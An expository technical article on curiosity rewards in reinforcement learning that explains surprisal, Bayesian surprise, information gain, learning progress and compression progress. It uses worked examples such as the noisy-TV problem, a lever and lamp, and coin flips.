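# Bayesian surprise, information gain and learning progress as curiosity signals

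## Prediction error, noise and the case for rewarding learning

Bayesian surprise, information gain and learning progress measure how much a system learns from what it observes. Machine learning researchers use them as curiosity signals, which are rewards that a program computes from its own experience so that it seeks instructive experience even when its task offers no feedback. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the program's beliefs, and information gain is the Bayesian surprise the program can expect before the observation arrives. Learning progress measures how much the program's predictions improve over a span of training. All three address a defect in prediction error, an older and simpler signal that rewards a program for wrong predictions even when it cannot learn to make better ones.

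### Why add a reward at all

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, shifts over time towards actions that brought more reward. Many agents also train a world model, which predicts the next observation from what the agent has seen and done. Nobody has to label the training data for this model, because the correct answer is the observation the agent receives next.

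This works well when rewards are frequent, but often they are not. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit. Until the agent first reaches the exit, every policy looks equally worthless and the agent has no signal to learn from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that became a standard hard case, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. An agent that presses buttons at random may never collect a reward.

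Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience and model, to the reward that the task supplies:

total reward = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward

The learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. The weight must be chosen carefully because a large bonus can outweigh the task reward. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) rescale the weight at every round of training to cap the average bonus at a set size. Without a task reward, the agent only explores.

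*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. Each agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents given only this reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a bonus for prediction error typically ended up reaching it every time.

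### Surprisal

The bonus in that maze was a form of surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigned to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome assigned a probability of 1 scores 0, the result of a fair coin toss scores 1, and an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. Many world models output no probabilities, only a single predicted image or a compressed description of one. Their squared prediction error still counts as surprisal because, up to constants, it equals the surprisal under a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction.

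In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, an agent that maximises surprisal heads for unfamiliar places. Its world model has trained on the places it has visited, so surprisal is lower there. Once the agent reaches an unfamiliar place, the model trains on the new observations, surprisal drops, and the agent has reason to move on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) described the controller in his first design as getting "bored" with a situation once the predictions about it have improved.

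This account depends on the surprisal dropping. Schmidhuber (2005) later wrote in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* that the design "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor improves wherever its error is high.

### A screen of static beside an unexplored room

An agent rewarded for surprisal stands in a corridor. On one side is a screen of 100 pixels, each redrawn at random as black or white at every moment. On the other side is the door to a room the agent has never entered, with a still picture of 100 black or white pixels on its far wall. At first the world model gives each pixel an even chance of being black or white, so a look at either the screen or the picture yields 100 bits of surprisal. After enough looks the model has learned the picture, and the picture's surprisal is close to zero. Every look at the screen still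 yields 100 bits, because even a perfect model gives each pattern a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 100. The agent therefore stays in front of the screen and never explores what lies beyond the room.

In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a screen of noise because it can't predict what will appear next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls this a "stochastic trap". A coin to toss would have the same effect as the television. The trap is worse when the agent holds the remote control, because it can then produce noise wherever it is. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking, in which a policy collects a lot of reward without doing what the designer wanted. The error stays highest in front of the screen, although watching yields no useful information. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid world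 of half fixed pictures and half static, and within a few thousand steps their error-seeking agent was spending all its time in the static.

Uncertainty about the picture is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and more data can reduce it. The next frame of static is uncertain because of chance in the world, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the agent collects. The agent receives only the surprisal, which combines both kinds.

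Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation lists two causes of prediction error besides scarce data and chance. The first is that the model is too simple or lacks information that the prediction requires. The second is that training fails to find the best predictor the model could represent. A film of the successive digits of pi involves no chance, but a small network with a short memory could predict it no better than static. A curiosity signal should therefore depend on whether the particular learner would get better at predicting something, and only indirectly on whether that thing is random. Bhaskara and Wang count it as an advantage when a reward leaves out whatever the model cannot learn, because a model of limited size has no capacity to waste on it.

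How much this problem matters is debatable. Achiam and Sastry accept that surprisal leads to noise-seeking once the world model is correct, but they argue that the bonus provides most of its benefit long before then, and that an agent that has found the task reward by that time should not be harmed. The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues offers some support, since they saw no such effect in their games and had to put a television in the maze to produce it. But this defence covers only noise that starts to matter late. The screen in the corridor yields its full 100 bits from the first look, while the agent still has everything else to discover. The defence also fails for an agent with no task reward, which has no other incentive to draw it away from the noise.

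### Two remedies

One remedy is to reward the agent for changes in its beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about how its world works, and an observation earns more reward the more it shifts those probabilities. Once the agent has concluded that a screen shows static, another pattern of static doesn't shift them, so it earns no reward.

The other approach is to reward improvement in prediction, measured as the fall in the world model's error over some span of training. Training cannot lower the error on static below a certain level, so the agent soon gets no reward for watching it.

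Both remedies also stop rewarding the agent for what it already knows, so it takes an interest in things that are neither trivial nor impossible to learn. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) illustrates this with an infant. The movement of walls is too easy to predict. The colour of the next car to pass the window is new every time, but there is nothing to learn from it. The infant's own hand movements in response to arm commands are hard to predict at first but become easier to predict with practice, so, on the paper's hypothesis, the infant attends to them.

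Raw prediction error is still used as a reward in large part because it takes less computation than the alternatives. Error is available after a single prediction, whereas measuring a change in belief or an improvement in prediction requires comparing two states of the learner. Burda and colleagues judged measures of improvement too computationally demanding to scale up. Their agent instead predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network given the current observation, which fully determines that output.

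### Measuring a change in belief

An agent's beliefs before an observation are its prior, and its beliefs afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the unexplored room contains a lever and a lamp, and the agent considers two hypotheses. Either the lever lights the lamp on every pull, or the lamp comes on by chance half the time. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2. It pulls the lever and the lamp lights. This outcome had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. On the next pull the lamp stays dark. That is impossible under the first hypothesis, so the second now has a probability of 1.

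The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures each of these shifts. It is the sum over all hypotheses of the posterior probability times the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability. A hypothesis whose posterior probability is zero contributes nothing. The sum is zero only when the prior and posterior are equal.

| Pull | Lamp | Probability that the lever controls the lamp, before → after | Surprisal (bits) | KL divergence from prior to posterior (bits) |
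|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lights | 1/2 → 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 2 | stays dark | 2/3 → 0 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | lights | 0 → 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | stays dark | 0 → 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last column shows the Bayesian surprise of each pull. The information gain is the average Bayesian surprise over the possible outcomes, calculated before the pull. From the third pull on, the lamp works like a noisy television, because each further pull gives 1 bit of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise.

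KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping the prior and posterior on the second pull changes the divergence from 1.58 bits to infinity. Once an agent assigns a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability back to 2/3, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

The same quantity shows exactly what is wrong with surprisal. Achiam and Sastry apply it to a different pair of distributions, the true probabilities of what happens next and the world model's probabilities. Average surprisal equals the divergence between these two plus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the average surprisal that a perfect model would still incur. Suppose the lamp is in fact random. On the first pull, the undecided agent gives "lights" a probability of 3/4, but the true probability is 1/2. Its average surprisal is 1.21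 bits, of which 0.21 bits are error that learning can remove and 1 bit is irreducible chance. In a deterministic world the entropy is zero, so surprisal is a fair measure of how much remains to be learned. In a noisy world the agent would have to subtract the entropy, but calculating it requires the true probabilities that the agent is trying to learn.

### Where the ideas came from

Statisticians had a measure of information gain long before anyone built a curious machine. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to score an experiment by how much information it adds to a prior. He intended the score for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. In 1990 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a neural controller in proportion to the errors of its world model. In 1991 he proposed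 rewarding the model's improvements instead, arguing that a controller seeking error will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. His later memoir, *Deep Learning* (2020), describes this change as a move from the error to its first derivative over the course of training. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi brought Bayesian surprise to attention research and, as Oudeyer and colleagues recount, found that surprising visual features attract people's eye movements when they look freely at a scene. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, later adopted both Bayesian surprise and prediction error. VIME approximated Bayesian surprise in 2016. A year later Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived interest in plain one-step prediction error, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), and agents were again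 vulnerable to fixating on unpredictable noise, known as the noisy-TV problem. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) tested 14 competing signals against one another.

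## Theory of information gain

The lever and lamp involved two hypotheses, but the same arithmetic works for any number. Let P(M) be the probability that an agent gives to hypothesis M before an observation D, and P(M | D) the probability it gives afterwards. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define the surprise of D as the KL divergence between posterior and prior:

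Bayesian surprise of D = sum over all M of P(M | D) × log [P(M | D) / P(M)]

When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as all the possible biases of a coin, an integral replaces the sum. Itti and Baldi stress that surprise depends on the observer as well as on the data. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) gives the example of the genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters that means a great deal to a medical researcher and nothing to a layman.

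Information gain is the average of this quantity over everything the agent might observe:

information gain = sum over all D of P(D) × Bayesian surprise of D

Here P(D) is the agent's own prediction, the average of P(D | M) over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can therefore calculate the gain before it acts and pick the action that offers the most, although an action may also matter for what it makes observable later. Lindley proposed this score for experiments in 1956. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) also credit David MacKay's work from 1992 and treat information gain as the ideal that curiosity rewards that take less computation should approximate.

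Before the first pull of the lever, the undecided agent expects the lamp to light with probability 3/4 and stay dark with probability 1/4. Seeing it light would give 0.08 bits of surprise. Seeing it stay dark would give 1 bit, because that would rule out one of the two hypotheses. The information gain of the pull is the average of these two values weighted by their probabilities, 0.31 bits.

Information gain also equals the average fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, but a single observation can leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then sees something nine times as probable under the second. Both hypotheses now have a probability of 0.5. The entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, although the agent has learned something, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits. Baldi rejects the change in entropy as a measure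 of surprise because, unlike the KL divergence, it can be negative.

### Wows and outliers

Itti and Baldi call their unit of surprise the "wow". A hypothesis scores one wow if its probability doubles and minus one if it halves. The total is the average of these scores, weighted by the posterior probabilities. A wow is numerically equal to a bit, so the second pull of the lever, which settled the question, scored 1.58 wows. But the two units measure different things. *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) measures the amount of information in a piece of data by the size of its effect on the observer's beliefs.

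By this measure, a very improbable event can produce no surprise. Itti and Baldi consider an observation that has a tiny probability, say one in a million, under both of two rival hypotheses. The surprisal is 20 bits, but Bayes' rule multiplies both prior probabilities by the same number, so rescaling returns them to their original values. If the observation had a probability of two in a million under one hypothesis and one in a million under the other, an undecided agent would move to 2/3 and 1/3, as it did when the lamp first lit. The surprise would again be 0.08 bits, because the update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. A detector that looks for improbable events would flag both cases as major.

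Baldi describes it as a paradox that television static, or "white snow", is the most boring of all programmes yet carries the most Shannon information. Static is surprising by both Shannon's measure and the Bayesian one only when it first appears, because it may then signal a storm or a toddler playing with the remote control.

### Separating learning from chance

A short derivation shows why the static drops out. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

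P(M | D) / P(M) = P(D | M) / P(D)

so the factor by which the observation raises the hypothesis is also the factor by which the hypothesis raises the observation. Put the right-hand side into the definition of Bayesian surprise, then average over observations:

information gain = average of [log P(D | M) − log P(D)]

The average runs over all pairs of hypothesis and observation. The average of −log P(D) is the surprisal that the agent expects. The average of −log P(D | M) is the surprisal it would still expect if somebody told it which hypothesis was true. That remainder is the aleatoric entropy. Rearranging gives

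expected surprisal = information gain + aleatoric entropy

For the first pull of the lever, the figures are 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50 bits. The last term is 0.50 because the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to a hypothesis under which the outcome is certain and 1/2 to one under which the outcome has 1 bit of entropy.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove the identity for an agent moving through an environment. An agent that seeks prediction error stays in front of the noisy television because learning cannot remove the aleatoric term.

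Achiam and Sastry's decomposition of surprisal, in the previous section, used the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. The identity here uses only the agent's beliefs, so the agent can compute both terms. But both terms are only expectations under those beliefs, which may be wrong. With a random lamp, for instance, the agent expects 0.81 bits of surprisal from the first pull but will get 1.21 bits on average, as calculated earlier.

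Removing the aleatoric term stops noise from attracting the agent, but gives the agent no reason to avoid noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric entropy from the information gain. The agent is meant to explore while there is something to learn. Once it has learned how a region works, the gain is close to zero and the penalty steers it towards actions with predictable results.

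### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent knows that a coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, and initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Natural logarithms are more convenient here and give the information gain in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The agent starts with a flat prior over p, the coin's probability of heads. It therefore expects heads with probability 1/2, and the first flip has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p, and the rescaled posterior density is 2p. The Bayesian surprise is the integral of 2p × ln(2p) from 0 to 1, which is ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. Tails gives the same surprise, so the information gain is also 0.193 nats. The remaining 0.5 nats of surprisal is the entropy of a flip, averaged over all possible biases.

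The table shows what the agent expects from its next flip if exactly half of the flips so far have landed heads.

| Flips so far | Expected surprisal (nats) | Information gain (nats) | Aleatoric entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.653 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.688 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.693 |

The surprisal is the same in every row because the agent's prediction is 1/2 in each. After 100 flips, its belief is concentrated near 1/2, and one more flip barely changes it. The total surprisal over those 100 flips is 71.4 nats, while the divergence between the flat prior and the final belief is 1.6 nats.

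An individual flip can still be far more informative than the agent expected. After nine heads in a row, a tenth head gives 0.004 nats of Bayesian surprise and a tail gives 0.378. Since the agent thinks a tail is unlikely, the information gain of the tenth flip is only 0.038 nats.

Baldi shows that the surprise of each new data point, whether a coin flip or a noisy measurement, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of points so far. The reward therefore fades gradually, and an agent that compares actions by their information gain stops flipping the coin as soon as another action offers more.

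### Noisy measurements

The coin has an exact answer because the posterior belongs to the same family of curves as the prior. Baldi works through several such cases, among them an agent that measures a fixed quantity with an imperfect instrument. Let the agent's belief about the quantity be a bell curve with variance τ², and let the instrument's errors follow a bell curve with variance σ². With the divergence as Itti and Baldi define it, the result is

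information gain = ½ ln (1 + τ² / σ²)

Noise in the instrument lowers the information gain but raises the expected surprisal, which is ½ ln [2πe (σ² + τ²)]. With a prior standard deviation of τ = 1, an instrument with a noise standard deviation of σ = 1 gives 0.35 nats of expected information gain and 1.77 nats of expected surprisal, while one with σ = 2 gives 0.11 and 2.22. An agent that seeks surprisal will therefore choose the noisier, less informative instrument.

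Outside such convenient families, Baldi expected that the integral over hypotheses would generally need Monte Carlo methods, which estimate it from random samples.

### Rival definitions of surprise

Itti and Baldi present their definition of surprise as the only consistent one under minimal assumptions. They start from the result that a consistent treatment of uncertainty has to follow the rules of Bayesian probability. Under those rules, data change an observer's prior into a posterior, so a measure of surprise has to compare the two. This argument is persuasive if surprise means a change of belief, but it does not single out the KL divergence, which Itti and Baldi choose for its theoretical advantages. One advantage is that its value is the same whether a coin is described by its odds of heads or its probability of heads, but other measures of difference also have this property.

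The argument doesn't settle the direction of the divergence either. Baldi's 2002 paper swaps the prior and posterior and remarks that the asymmetry does not matter in most cases, but it can matter a great deal for a curious agent. The swapped version is infinite for the second pull of the lever, and because the first pull could also have ruled out a hypothesis, its expected surprise would be infinite too. The swapped version also doesn't average to the information gain, so the surprisal identity no longer holds. Even when both versions are finite, they can differ widely. If the agent treats the 100 coin flips as one observation, the swapped divergence is 28.6 nats instead of 1.6.

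A more basic disagreement is whether surprise means a change of belief at all. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare ten measures from neuroscience and machine learning, which become 18 when they count variants separately. They sort these into four groups:

- Prediction surprise measures how unexpected an observation was. Surprisal and squared prediction error belong here.
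- Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly an observation suggests that the world has changed. The Bayes factor surprise, for example, divides the observation's probability under the agent's original prior by its probability under the agent's current beliefs.
- Confidence-corrected surprise is meant to be larger when the agent was more confident. It compares the agent's current belief with the belief that the latest observation alone would support.
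- Information gain surprise measures how far the agent's beliefs moved. This group contains Bayesian surprise and also postdictive surprise, which tracks the agent's predictions about observations instead of its beliefs about hypotheses.

The next table gives each measure's score when the coin lands heads and the prior is flat. The scores are in nats, except the Bayes factor, which is a ratio.

| Measure | First flip | After 100 flips with 50 heads |
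|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Bayes factor surprise | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 0.307 | 1.597 |
| Bayesian surprise, Itti and Baldi's direction | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Bayesian surprise, Baldi's 2002 direction | 0.307 | 0.005 |
| Postdictive surprise | 0.059 | 0.00005 |

Only Bayesian and postdictive surprise decrease as the agent learns about the coin. Confidence-corrected surprise grows fivefold, so an agent rewarded with it would get more reward from the coin as it had less left to learn.

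The other measures are still valid for other purposes. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the Bayes factor surprise determines how far an ideal learner should discard what it has learned and return to its original prior. Suppose an event has a probability of 1/2 under the original prior and 1/100 under the current belief, and the world has a 1/100 chance of changing at each step. If the event happens, the Bayes factor surprise is 1/2 divided by 1/100, or 50, and the learner should put a weight of about 1/3 on starting again from the prior.

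Itti and Baldi's claim of uniqueness is therefore too strong. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a reward meant to disappear when nothing is left to learn has to track some change in the learner. Researchers also disagree about what to call "surprise". *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* uses Itti and Baldi's term but notes that other researchers call the same divergence "model updating" and keep "surprise" for Shannon's measure.

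Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that surprisal alone does not determine Bayesian surprise. Computing Bayesian surprise requires the agent's whole distribution over hypotheses, which is much harder to obtain than the probability of a single event.

### Lasting parameters and passing states

The coin's reward fades because the agent is learning about something that stays the same. In Elmoznino and colleagues' version of the identity, a hidden parameter governs how the environment responds to actions and stays fixed throughout the episode. The agent updates its beliefs about that parameter exactly by Bayes' rule, and its prior matches the distribution the environments are drawn from. For the gain to fade, the data must also eventually lead the agent to the true parameter, which must therefore be among its hypotheses.

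*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) shows that an agent can keep gaining information forever when the unknown is a temporary state. Many world models infer a hidden state from each observation, and a designer might reward the agent for how much each observation changes its beliefs about that state. Suppose the agent repeatedly throws a fair die, and the hidden state is the face that comes up. Before each throw, every face has a probability of 1/6, and afterwards the agent knows which one came up. Every throw therefore yields ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information, however many throws came before it.

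The identity still holds, but it no longer helps, because the face fully determines the observation. The aleatoric term is therefore zero, and all of the surprisal counts as information. An agent that watched the screen of 100 random pixels and treated the current frame as the hidden state would receive a reward of 100 bits at every look, the same as an error-seeking agent.

This problem disappears if the agent measures information gain about the die's six fixed probabilities instead. With a flat prior over those probabilities, the first throw yields 0.34 nats. After 600 throws in which each face has come up 100 times, the next throw yields 0.004. Furutanpey and Dustdar likewise keep the gain about parameters in their reward and leave out the gain about states. They note that when an agent can fully observe the state, the gain about the state equals the entire entropy of the agent's prediction.

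Learning about a state can be useful. For example, the location of a key is a state worth learning because the key will probably still be there in a minute. Seeing how a die landed, however, doesn't help the agent predict the next throw.

### Wrong hypotheses and changing worlds

Bayesian surprise can also persist when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, starting with on, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that the lamp lights with a probability of 3/4 each time, or with a probability of 1/4. It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. After "on", it raises the first to 3/4 and lowers the second to 1/4, and after "off", it returns both to 1/2. This cycle repeats forever, producing 0.131 nats of Bayesian surprise at each "on" and 0.144 at each "off", although an agent that also considered alternation could predict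 the lamp perfectly.

Adding every fixed probability between 0 and 1 to the agent's list of hypotheses stops the endless reward but doesn't help the agent predict the lamp. It settles on a probability of 1/2, its Bayesian surprise falls towards zero, and it loses interest. Baldi warns more generally that low surprise means the data no longer inform the agent about the hypotheses it has, which may all be poor.

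In a changing environment, even an agent with the right hypotheses never finishes learning. Modirshanechi and colleagues model change as a fixed probability, at every step, that the environment draws a new parameter from the original prior. To allow for this, the agent mixes a little of that prior back into its beliefs before each observation, so it never becomes certain and the information gain never falls to zero. If somebody swaps the coin before every flip, each flip yields 0.193 nats about a coin that the agent will not see again. The coin's bias is then a passing state, like the face of the die. If swaps are rare, the gain is smaller but useful, because it improves the agent's predictions until the next swap.

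Change also makes the definition of Bayesian surprise ambiguous, because the agent could compare its new belief with its old one as it stood either before or after mixing in the prior. Modirshanechi and colleagues formalise both options. If a curiosity reward uses the belief before mixing, even an observation that carries no information produces some reward, because the mixing has already moved the belief.

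An agent whose updates depart from Bayes' rule can keep earning reward in a world that never changes. Suppose an agent estimates a coin's chance of heads by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the coin is fair, the estimate moves by 0.05 on average at every flip, however many flips the agent has seen. An exact Bayesian's estimate would move less and less. A neural network trained with a constant step size can behave similarly. An agent such as VIME, which uses a variational approximation to measure the change in its beliefs about its network's weights, may therefore keep earning reward from noise if the approximation is poor.

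## Theory of learning progress and compression progress

A neural network with a constant step size keeps shifting its estimate of a fair coin's probability of heads. The estimate moves up as often as down, and the network's predictions get no better. A reward for learning progress depends only on whether the predictions have improved, not on how far the estimate has moved.

### Schmidhuber's four networks

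Schmidhuber built his 1991 system from four neural networks: the world model, a confidence network that predicts the size of the world model's error in the current situation, a controller that chooses actions, and a network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

At each step the agent takes the controller's preferred action, or occasionally a random one, and the world model trains on the result. The confidence network then trains on the size of the world model's prediction error, which changes its estimate of the error for that situation. The reward is the old estimate minus the new one. If the estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the reward is 0.04, and if it rises, the reward is negative. In front of a screen of static, the estimate fluctuates around the average error, so positive and negative rewards cancel.

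As long as the confidence network's estimate of the world model's error in a situation changes only when the agent is there, the rewards from that situation add up to the first estimate minus the latest one. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.40 can therefore earn at most 0.40 there, however often it returns. But the reward also reflects the confidence network's mistakes. If it at first overestimates the error on static, the agent earns reward as the estimate falls, even though the world model has learned nothing.

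Schmidhuber also proposed replacing the confidence network with one that predicts how training will change the world model's output. The reward is the absolute value of that prediction. When the world model tracks a fair coin with a constant step size, as in the earlier example, its estimate moves by about 0.05 at every flip, but the upward and downward moves average out to zero. The network learns to predict this average, so the agent eventually gets no reward from the coin. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging would keep the reward at about 0.05 per flip indefinitely.

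Schmidhuber tested the agent in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. He scored the world model only on the deterministic reactions. Its squared error fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent concentrated on states where the model could still improve. The experiment shows that the agent explored selectively, but it included no comparison other than random exploration, so it doesn't show that rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error. A recent method by Hou and colleagues also uses a pair of networks to monitor learning progress.

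An agent rewarded for past improvement can still learn to seek out patterns it has never seen. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a room where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent can learn the policy of opening the next unopened red box.

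### Counting saved bits

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, restated the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Its reward is

compression progress = bits needed for the history under the old model − bits needed under the new model

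The agent has to test both models on the same history, as Schmidhuber (2008) states in *Driven by Compression Progress*. Otherwise it could earn reward by turning from the static to a dark wall, since its error would fall without any learning.

In the 2010 version, the bit count includes the length of the model as well as the bits needed to correct its predictions. The table shows why, using the screen and the picture of 100 black or white pixels from the corridor example. It compares an old model that stores nothing about either with a new model that stores everything the agent saw in ten looks.

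| Ten looks at | Old model (bits) | New model: stored patterns + corrections (bits) | Compression progress | Progress if model length is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark wall, already predictable | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The still picture | 1,000 | 100 + 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| The screen of static | 1,000 | 1,000 + 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The agent gets no reward from the wall because there are no bits left to save. It gets none from the static either, because each bit removed from the corrections adds a bit to the model. If the bit count excluded the model's length, the agent could earn reward by memorising noise.

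Oddly, a fast learner can earn less than a slow one under this definition. Suppose the agent stores the picture after the first look. It has replaced 100 bits of corrections with 100 bits of model, so it has made no progress, and it predicts the next nine looks perfectly. It earns nothing in total, while the slow learner in the table earns 900 bits. Summed over time, compression progress measures how many bits the agent could have saved by knowing from the start what it knows now, so an agent that generalises immediately earns little.

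Schmidhuber's papers also describe a measure that adds the logarithm of the model's running time to its length, so that halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. In the full scheme, the search for a better model runs separately from the controller and may take many steps. The reward can therefore arrive long after the action that led to it, and the learning algorithm has to identify that action.

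What counts as noise depends on the compressor. The digits of pi look random to a learner that only collects statistics on recent digits, but a learner that can search for programs would make enormous compression progress when it found the short program that generates them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this distinction by dividing the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract and a remainder that looks random to that observer.

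*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) compares compression progress with information gain and learning progress. Unlike compression progress, information gain doesn't usually count the length of the model. Learning progress doesn't count it either, and can use any measure of error or performance. The three overlap, but none of them contains the others.

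### The link to Bayesian surprise

Under certain conditions, compression progress is a KL divergence between the agent's old and new beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, derive this from a way of encoding data with a belief instead of a single model. The length of the code is the average number of bits that the history needs under the hypotheses, weighted by the belief, plus the divergence of the belief from the original prior. This sum can be rewritten as

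code length = −log P(history) + KL(belief ‖ exact posterior)

Here KL(A ‖ B) stands for the average of log (A / B), weighted by A. The first term doesn't depend on the belief, so it cancels when the agent compares its old belief with its new one on the same history:

compression progress = KL(old belief ‖ exact posterior) − KL(new belief ‖ exact posterior)

If the agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule, its new belief is the posterior and the second term is zero. The old belief is the prior for the latest observation, so the remaining term is KL(prior ‖ posterior). Bayesian surprise has the arguments in the opposite order, KL(posterior ‖ prior).

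Before the first pull of the lever, the undecided agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the lever always lights the lamp and 1/2 to chance. The outcome "lights" takes 0 bits to encode under the first hypothesis and 1 bit under the second, so the average under the old belief is 0.5 bits. After the lamp lights, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the average falls to 0.333 bits. Adding 0.082 bits for the new belief's divergence from the prior gives 0.415 bits. The agent therefore saves 0.085 bits, close to the Bayesian surprise of 0.082 bits.

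When the lamp stays dark on the second pull, the reversed divergence is infinite, as the previous section noted. This is because the old belief gave a probability of 2/3 to a hypothesis under which a dark lamp was impossible, and no code based on that hypothesis can describe the outcome.

Houthooft and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions in their experiments. They explain that the two are nearly equal when beliefs change slightly. Their agent also describes each weight of its network by a bell curve, which never rules out any value, so the infinite case could not arise.

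Bayesian surprise and compression progress differ more when inference is inexact. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between an old and a new belief, which is never negative, so an agent rewarded for it gains from every change in its beliefs. Compression progress is negative whenever the new belief fits the history worse than the old one did, so an agent whose beliefs fluctuate without improving would lose reward for some of the changes.

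### Rewards above and below information gain

Measuring progress by retraining a network after every observation takes a lot of computation. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether an in-context learner could be used instead. An in-context learner is a sequence model, such as a transformer, trained on many sample environments. In a new environment, its predictions improve as observations are added to its input, although its weights stay fixed. The analysis assumes these predictions match those of an exact Bayesian agent.

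They compare surprisal with two rewards for progress. The description-length reward measures how much better the model would have predicted an observation if it had already learned from that observation. The new sum-over-the-future reward measures how much better the model predicts all later observations when it has seen the current one than when the current one is masked.

The theory is simplest in experimental design, where each result depends on the chosen action and on hidden rules, but not on earlier results. The lever and lamp are an example. The table gives the average of each reward for the undecided agent's first pull.

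| Reward for the first pull | Expected value (bits) |
|---|---|
| Sum over the future, 1 later pull | 0.074 |
| Sum over the future, 5 later pulls | 0.268 |
| Sum over the future, 10 later pulls | 0.309 |
| Information gain | 0.311 |
| Description length | 0.364 |
| Surprisal | 0.811 |

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this order between the two progress rewards and information gain holds throughout experimental design. The description-length reward is higher than information gain because it scores the updated belief on the same observation that produced the update. When the lamp first lights, the agent's probability for "lights" rises from 3/4 to 5/6, partly because the agent has fitted its belief to that result. The sum over the future is lower than information gain because it gives an observation no credit for whatever the agent couldn't use by the end of the episode. With only one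 later pull, the agent has a single chance to use what it learned from the first.

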